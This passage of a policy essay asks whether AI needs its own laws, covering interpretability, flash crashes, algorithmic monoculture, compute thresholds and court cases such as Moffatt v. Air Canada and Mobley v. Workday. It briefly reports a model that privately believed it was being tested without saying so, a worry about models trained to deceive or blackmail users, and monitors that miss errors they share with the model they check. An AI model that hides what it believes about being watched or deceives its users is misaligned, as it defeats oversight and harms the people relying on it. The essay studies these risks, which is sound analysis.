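A bank can often avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. Babic and colleagues favour this for important decisions, though they warn that it may not work for images, text or genetic data. A loan application is mostly a few dozen facts about income, debts and past payments, and Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on such data. A bank that chooses an opaque model anyway has created its own difficulty, and shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse for explaining less to Marta than an officer would have to.

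### Looking inside the model

No simple model can do what a chatbot does, so developers of general-purpose models cannot avoid opacity by using one. They rely instead on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.

Interpretability researchers have lowered their immediate ambitions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by taking them apart into meaningful components. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Urgency is part of the reason, since models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down and developers need to find out why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

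Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language than giving a full account of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. One learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, which fails if the description leaves out too much. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention it. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked the results by other means. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

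Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the whole network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Earlier work had found neurons that seemed to mix unrelated ideas, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under this hypothesis, the mixing came mostly from fixable faults in early models and in the tools for studying them. If that is right, the one kind of opacity that seemed special to AI may be temporary, and rules based on it should be easy to repeal.

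Even imperfect interpretability tools could support a norm that applies only to AI. After a serious incident, a regulator could require the developer to examine the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Nobody could examine a human technician's thoughts this way, and the technician would be entitled to refuse even if they could.

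## Do speed and copying call for rules of their own?

Speed and exact copying are both older than AI, so anyone who wants special rules because of them has to show what AI changes. When people say that AI is too fast for existing rules, some mean that it acts before anyone can stop it, and others mean that it develops faster than legislators can respond. Copying causes a different problem, because every copy of a model repeats the same mistakes. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, an emergency stop button does not help legislators keep up with AI development.

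### Lessons from the stock market

Finance has decades of experience with machines that act faster than people can intervene, and Maner already used computerised trading as an example in the 1990s. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Chilton, a commissioner at the American futures regulator, explained in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion.

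The program was simple. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. But volume tends to rise in a panic, as fast traders pass contracts back and forth, so the program could sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing.

Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, its system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the fault to a change Knight had made to its code in 2005. The change broke a function that Knight did not mean to use but never removed. A botched update in July 2012 caused the system to run that function, and it could then no longer recognise when it had filled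 an order.

Neither program needed modern AI. The first followed a rule that would fit on a postcard, and the second was simply broken.

Regulators now require several safeguards. Exchanges briefly halt trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. Chilton asked for such "deep breath mechanisms" soon after the 2010 crash, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to check orders against pre-set limits before the orders reach the market. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

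None of these rules depends on AI. The EU rule covers any algorithm, even a very simple one, that decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement. Trading halts also work on frightened human traders, and American exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987.

Speed was also only part of the problem at Knight. The SEC's rule was already in force, but Knight's controls could not block orders that took the firm past its own limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. Staff had only minutes to limit the losses that morning, but the firm could have deleted the faulty function at any time in the previous seven years.

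### What AI adds to speed

Trading is unusually easy to stop. Every order has a numerical size and passes through an exchange or a similar system, and a five-minute pause rarely does much harm. When an AI agent reorganises a company's files, emails its suppliers and changes its bookings, those actions don't all pass through one system. The company can cap the agent's spending, but it is harder to decide how many changes to customer records are too many. Stopping halfway can also do damage, for instance if an agent has moved half of a hospital's patient records to a new system. The company has to design limits and stopping points for each task, mainly because agents can do so many different things.

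Speed matters more when AI accelerates one half of a process and leaves the other half to people. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

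Repairs have not always kept up with the flaws AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security. But volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software, and they cannot work through hundreds of reports in a weekend.

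Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and wait before publishing the details, often for 90 days. That is plenty of time for someone who receives two reports a month, but not for someone who receives 200. A company that hired a thousand human researchers could overwhelm a maintainer in the same way, so the convention needs an allowance for volume rather than a special rule for AI. **People chose the numbers in many general rules with human workers in mind, and AI can make such a number wrong even when the reason for the rule is still good.**

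Speed also makes companies rely more on one model to monitor another, since nobody can approve every step of an agent that takes thousands an hour. How well this monitoring works depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

### One applicant, ten employers

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one variety of a crop and can lose everything to one disease. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue against it on moral grounds in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). If one employer rejects a woman for an arbitrary reason, she can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same arbitrary reason can shut her out of a whole field of work. As Hedden and Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Creel and Hellman propose making it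 illegal for one company's algorithm "to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending".

Suppose a well-qualified accountant applies to ten firms, and each firm's screening wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million (0.2^10) if the firms' errors are independent, but one in five if they all use the same model in the same way.

That makes monoculture look disastrous, but it leaves out the other applicants. Suppose 100 people apply to all ten firms, which have one vacancy each, and every firm interviews the 25 people it ranks highest. If the rankings are completely unrelated, each applicant has a 75 per cent chance of missing out at any one firm and a 5.6 per cent chance (0.75 to the power of ten) of missing out everywhere. If the firms share a ranking, 75 per cent miss out everywhere. The number of people who end up without a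 job is the same in both cases:

| | People who get an interview | Interviews for each of them | People hired | People not hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated rankings | About 94 | Between two and three on average | 10 | 90 |
| One shared ranking | 25 | Ten | 10 | 90 |

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. They argue that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best person left when the second one hires. Monoculture can even help people who have little time to apply for jobs. In simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when firms ranked people at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. They were only about twice as likely when all the firms used the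 same model.

This defence works for jobs because somebody else gets the job the accountant loses. It is weaker for loans because banks do not have a fixed number to give out. If every bank's model wrongly rates a reliable borrower as risky, she gets no loan, and nobody else may get one in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed passing score would shut out more people under monoculture, but they object that assuming such a score in hiring would imply that using different algorithms creates more jobs.

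Monoculture can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other chooses, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own evaluators.

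When both firms use the algorithm, the trouble comes at the second hire, because the second firm has to take the next name on the same list and inherits any mistakes in the ranking. If it draws up its own list, it gets a separate judgment of the candidates. In many realistic models, when two equally good lists disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name. So a second list can be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate. But a nearly perfect algorithm would find the two best people, so the result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the evaluators.

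The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan are more worried about learning. If everyone shares the same information and always picks what looks best, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never get another chance. In their simulations, several groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more reliably than one group that shared everything.

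### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying models from different companies does less to prevent monoculture than employers might expect. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market where 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, whereas about 0.3 per cent would have got none if the models' rankings had been unrelated.

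More recent tests support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent represents only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

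People also share errors, but apparently less than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All these tests had known answers, and models may differ more on subjective judgments, such as assessing a CV.

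Shared errors also weaken automated supervision. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. A firm that uses one model to monitor another should therefore test whether the monitor catches the other's actual mistakes, even when the two models come from different companies.

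Ordinary products can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Shared faults in separately written programs are not new either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson described an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

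The law can deal with some of this without mentioning AI. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to consider whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier. It also lets regulators oversee critical suppliers that many banks share, whether they provide cloud services or AI models.

However, a list of suppliers would not reveal that models from different companies make the same mistakes. Shared errors of judgement are also harder to notice than a crash. Wrongful rejections from ten firms look like ordinary ones, and the firms have little reason to compare them. New York City requires employers to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that there has been little analysis of errors across employers.

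A regulator could find out by giving the same CVs to every widely used screening model. Doing this with thousands of human recruiters would be almost impossible, so a duty to submit models for joint testing would suit AI particularly well, though the reason for wanting a second opinion applies to people too. Joint testing also seems better than the ban Creel and Hellman propose, because the owner of a shared model can correct a fault everywhere at once, and Hedden and Raghavan think discrimination may be easier to detect when only one algorithm is responsible.

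### When technology outpaces the law

Legislation is slow partly for good reasons. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Officials might use AI to draft such a law faster, but people would still need time to read it, object to it and vote on it.

AI development has sped up. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that rate continued, a statute that took three years to pass would take effect after as much progress as six years would have brought at the earlier rate.

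The estimate is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and that it gets 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to score, so progress on messier work may be slower. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

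British legislators have faced a similar problem with drugs. Around 2010, shops were openly selling "legal highs", and whenever Parliament banned one, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. Parliament first gave ministers the power, from 2011, to ban a new substance for up to a year while experts studied it. In 2016 it went much further and banned the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and coffee. New molecules cannot make that rule out of date, but its breadth caused trouble in court. In 2017 some prosecutions over laughing gas collapsed because it was unclear whether an exception for medicines covered the gas, and the Court of Appeal had to rule that it did not.

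Rapid progress in AI supports both approaches. It worsens the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, which is a reason to act early. It also means that detailed rules written for this year's models will soon be wrong, which favors broad rules. These two arguments conflict only if an early rule has to be detailed.

The SEC's rule for brokers was early and broad. It required limits and adequate controls without setting the numbers, so it covered a fault at Knight that nobody had foreseen. But Knight decided what was adequate, and the regulator discovered the mistake only after the money was lost. A faster technology leaves less time to learn from accidents, so a broad duty needs inspectors who check compliance before anything goes wrong. Companies' own rules can fall behind too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found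 it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Unlike a new legal high, AI can help people invent its successor. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But if it is now strong enough to double the pace within a couple of years, legislators cannot assume that the gap between the technology and the law will stay the same size.

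They would also need to know how fast the technology is moving, which now depends largely on what companies choose to reveal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could speed up other developers. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect trade secrets, as drug regulators do. A duty to report confidentially how much AI is speeding up AI research would apply only to AI developers, and legislators would not have to rewrite it whenever the pace changed.

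## Should the law regulate general-purpose models or their uses?

Laws about uses work best when a system has only one use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what its customers will do with it, so it can study employment law and test the software on old applications. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee that a recruitment agency in Lyon will paste 80 CVs into its chatbot and ask for the best five. The agency knows how it is using the model but cannot inspect or repair the model. If the model marks down women who took time off to have children, the agency may never notice, and if it does, it can only reword its instructions or stop using the model.

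Lawmakers can respond by regulating the model, the agency's use of it, or the company that made it.

### Why models make a poor target

Wang and colleagues find four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI that matter to regulators:

- **Generality.** Most task-specific systems help somebody make a decision, so software for hiring, lending and housing raises similar concerns about fairness and appeals. A general-purpose model can also write bedtime stories, draft contracts and correct programs, and the concerns about these have little in common.
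- **Evaluation.** A developer can test a task-specific system on past cases with known answers. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its behaviour also depends on how other companies instruct or retrain it.
- **Areas of law.** Systems that generate text and images raise questions about copyright, defamation and weapons. Each area has its own legal tests and its own experts.
- **Supply.** One company may train the model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a product. American product law can hold the maker of a component liable if the component itself was defective. But once somebody has retrained a model, it is hard to separate the original component from the product.

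They conclude that a model is usually a poor thing to regulate. Its many uses share only technical properties, such as the model's size, so rules about the model tend to be broad but shallow. They therefore prefer rules about uses, except where their three conditions are met.

For the agency in Lyon, this is mostly right. French law already forbids discrimination in hiring, for reasons unrelated to AI. A rejected applicant can complain, and the authorities can find the agency. But the agency would then have to answer for a fault it could not have fixed. Some rules about models therefore help make laws about uses effective. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on those models.

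### Dangers that come before any use

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules about uses are a bad way to deal with some of the most serious risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users inherit the fault and can seldom detect it. It makes little sense to put the legal duty on users when the worry is that the model might blackmail or defraud them.

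Someone who wants a chatbot's help to grow a pathogen as a weapon will not obey a law about responsible use. A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, for instance if the developer uses it for the company's own security. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns developers that the AI Act may cover even models they never release to the public.

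In each of these cases the developer can act before anyone else. If it lets people download the model, there may be no chance for anyone to act after that.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They allow for rules about models where a catastrophe is possible, and think developers should stay responsible for what they can control. The two sides disagree mainly about how many risks could be catastrophic.

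Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that laws about uses can be more burdensome than laws about models, because many more people have to follow them. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that made decisions affecting access to things like jobs, banking and health care. It defined "decision" so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This is a good objection to the bill's wording, but a narrower law could cover only the choice of whom to interview or hire.

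### Electricity, telephones and hair bleach

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) compares AI with electricity and aviation and examines where the risk arises. With older general-purpose technologies, risk rarely arose in just one place.

British law requires electricity suppliers to keep the voltage in people's homes close to 230 volts. A large surge is dangerous whatever people have plugged in, and householders cannot prevent it. Toaster manufacturers, however, are responsible for the safety of their toasters, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to know which customers are using one.

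Wang and colleagues point out that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes organised by phone, or computer makers for crimes planned on a laptop. But only telephone companies could make their networks allow police to listen to calls, and since 1994 American law has required them to build networks that allow this for police with legal authority.

The law is stricter about some chemicals. Shops in the EU may not sell hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12 per cent to members of the public who don't have a licence, because people can use it to make explosives. Weaker solutions, which people use to bleach hair, remain on sale. Making bombs is already a crime, but a bomber will ignore that law, and prosecuting the bomber after an explosion is too late to prevent the harm.

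So lawmakers regulated these technologies at the source when the hazard was the same in every use, when only the supplier could act, or when the user would ignore the law and cause irreversible harm. A model that helps with cover letters is like electricity in this respect, while one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is more like strong peroxide. These precedents support giving developers a few specific duties, but not making them responsible for everything people do with a model.

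The peroxide rule relies on concentration, which a shopkeeper can read on the label and which has a lot to do with the danger. That advantage would be hard to reproduce for AI. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation in its training as a proxy.

### Counting the computation

The AI Act measures the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count them and which models the Act covers.

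The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations just to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and neither is one that only forecasts the weather. These exceptions address one of Wang and colleagues' worries, that a threshold might cover harmless climate models.

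The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it gives the model's developer extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

For many language models, developers can estimate the computation with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

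Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters and trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the EU's line. Small changes to the plan can put the model on the other side:

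| Plan | Operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| A model as capable as the one above, from a method that needs half the computation | 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| One trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

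The third row shows how the proxy fails when training becomes more efficient. The public would face the same model as in the second row, but the law would presume it risky in only one of the two cases.

The estimates are also rough. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵.

### What the count leaves out

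A threshold for training computation also leaves out the computation used to run a model. The model in the first row needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens before it answers, it needs 100 times as much computation and may solve much harder problems. Even so, training the model took as much computation as about 450 million of these longer answers.

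*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a model with only four billion parameters, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new method of applying extra computation at the time of use. The Chinese company Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 8.6 × 10²³ operations for Qwen3-4B, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

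Tools can also make a model more capable without further training. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools for reading and testing programs, found a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that many of the most impressive systems of this kind used models at or near the frontier. Regulators can therefore still use training computation to judge what a system can do, but it is a less reliable guide than it used to be.

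Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts as training. In distillation, a developer uses a large parent model to train a smaller one, which can gain much of the parent's ability. The Commission does not require the developer to count the computation that trained the parent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting it, and warns that other common exclusions would let developers hide much of their work.

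A similar gap affects companies that modify somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold spares thousands of firms that make small changes, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold.

### A filter that needs replacing

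The best defence of these thresholds is that they only identify which models deserve closer scrutiny. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using them this way, as a filter. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and a university laboratory that could never afford 10²⁵ operations can ignore the rule. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

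A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot get an exemption by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model safe, which is sensible because safeguards can fail. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

Any fixed number also becomes outdated. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under American export controls meant for supercomputers. The government soon raised the limit.

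The EU's threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who does not share that interest, also supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

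No single threshold can exempt harmless models and still cover small models that become powerful when people give them tools or time to reason, because raising it would exempt more of both.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to commission a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applies only to developers who find that their models are dangerous, developers have a reason not to check. A computation threshold avoids this problem if developers who cross it must test their models for dangerous capabilities.

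### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to the companies that build the most advanced AI. For example, it might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, because it keeps changing its models and the systems around them. Regulators can approve medicines one product at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. But the safety of a bank account depends on how well the bank is run, and bad management can quickly make a safe account risky.

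Some risks do not come from a single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is good at carrying out long plans and another that contains dangerous biological knowledge. Combining them could be riskier than using either alone, and a rule that covers each model separately would not address that added risk.

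Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The law could require the company to report any major new capabilities it has found at regular intervals, and to file an extra report before taking a particularly risky step.

A company could try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. They add that the rule would cover so few companies that this kind of evasion would be obvious.

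Cheap models are a harder problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Spending is also only a proxy for risk, and a frugal developer could build something dangerous for less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies. Goemans and colleagues add that regulating companies does little about models anyone can download, that licences may protect established firms from competition, and that compliance can become a formality. They would keep rules about models and add rules about companies.

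American and European law have both moved partly in this direction. SB 53 still uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers, but reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In July 2026 the EU gave its AI Office sole supervision of most products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. One regulator can then assess the model and the product together.

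The reason for regulating companies also applies to banks, so it is not specific to AI. But the inspectors would need to understand AI, and the rule would need a way to identify the companies it covers.

### Does the AI Act favour generalists?

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, criticise the AI Act for restricting some specialised systems more than general ones, and blame lobbying for this. They compare it to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes. In medicine, the less specialised doctor faces more restrictions.

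The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used. Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a chatbot is not high-risk merely because it could rank them. If a company builds a recruitment product on a general-purpose model, that product has to meet the same standards as a specialised one.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect before its rules for high-risk systems, which for now favours specialists. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for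 AI built into regulated products.

Once the recruitment rules apply, the complaint will have more force in cases like that of the agency in Lyon. Under the Act, someone who turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider. The agency could therefore become responsible for the quality of a system it cannot inspect. The original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, but not if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that sells recruitment software cannot avoid its own duties by putting such a statement in its terms of use.

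## Have general laws or laws written for AI dealt better with harm?

General law has done more about harm from AI so far. An airline passenger has won a refund, several bereaved families have reached settlements, and job applicants have kept a large discrimination case going for more than three years. Laws written for AI have achieved less, partly because legislators postponed or replaced two of the most ambitious ones before their main duties took effect. New York City's law on hiring tools has been in force since 2023, but few employers seem to follow it.

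### A refund from Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about cheaper fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to refund the difference.

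Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Under that law, a business must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, and must compensate anyone who loses money by reasonably relying on a careless mistake. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for it as for any other page. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

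*Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Moffatt would have had the same claim if the mistake had been in a leaflet.

The case does not settle how much care is reasonable with a chatbot whose answers nobody can fully predict. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An airline that had thoroughly tested a modern chatbot and found one wrong answer in ten thousand might argue that it had taken reasonable care. If that argument succeeded, a customer who received a wrong answer would bear the loss unless the law made the airline pay regardless of fault.

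### Who turned Derek Mobley down?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12.55 a.m. and got his rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability. Those laws bind employers, and Workday replied that it only sold software.

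In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. If companies had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be their agent. Judge Rita Lin imagined a vendor that sold employers a tool secretly designed to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so unless the vendor counted as an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

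Lin found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that distinguished an automated agent from a human one. She also saw no need to wait for Congress to act, since it had put the word "agent" in these laws decades ago. Her ruling closes one responsibility gap without a new law, but she made it at an early stage of the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Mobley has won several more rulings on what the law covers. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March Lin let job applicants bring claims under the federal age law's ban on disparate impact, meaning practices that disproportionately hurt a protected group, regardless of intent. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that this part of the law does not protect applicants. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June Lin also allowed a claim that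 the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications.

Proving the facts may be harder. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- For most of these people, there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked them at all.
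- The data that the parties obtained do not include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. The third argument is weaker than it looks. Most applications fail anyway, so a tool could make older people's chances much worse without changing the kind of reply they get. But nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

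General law can also become less effective when governments stop enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the guidance was later deleted, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. Applicants can still sue under that theory, but they have to find the lawyers and the evidence themselves.

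### When a chatbot counts as a product

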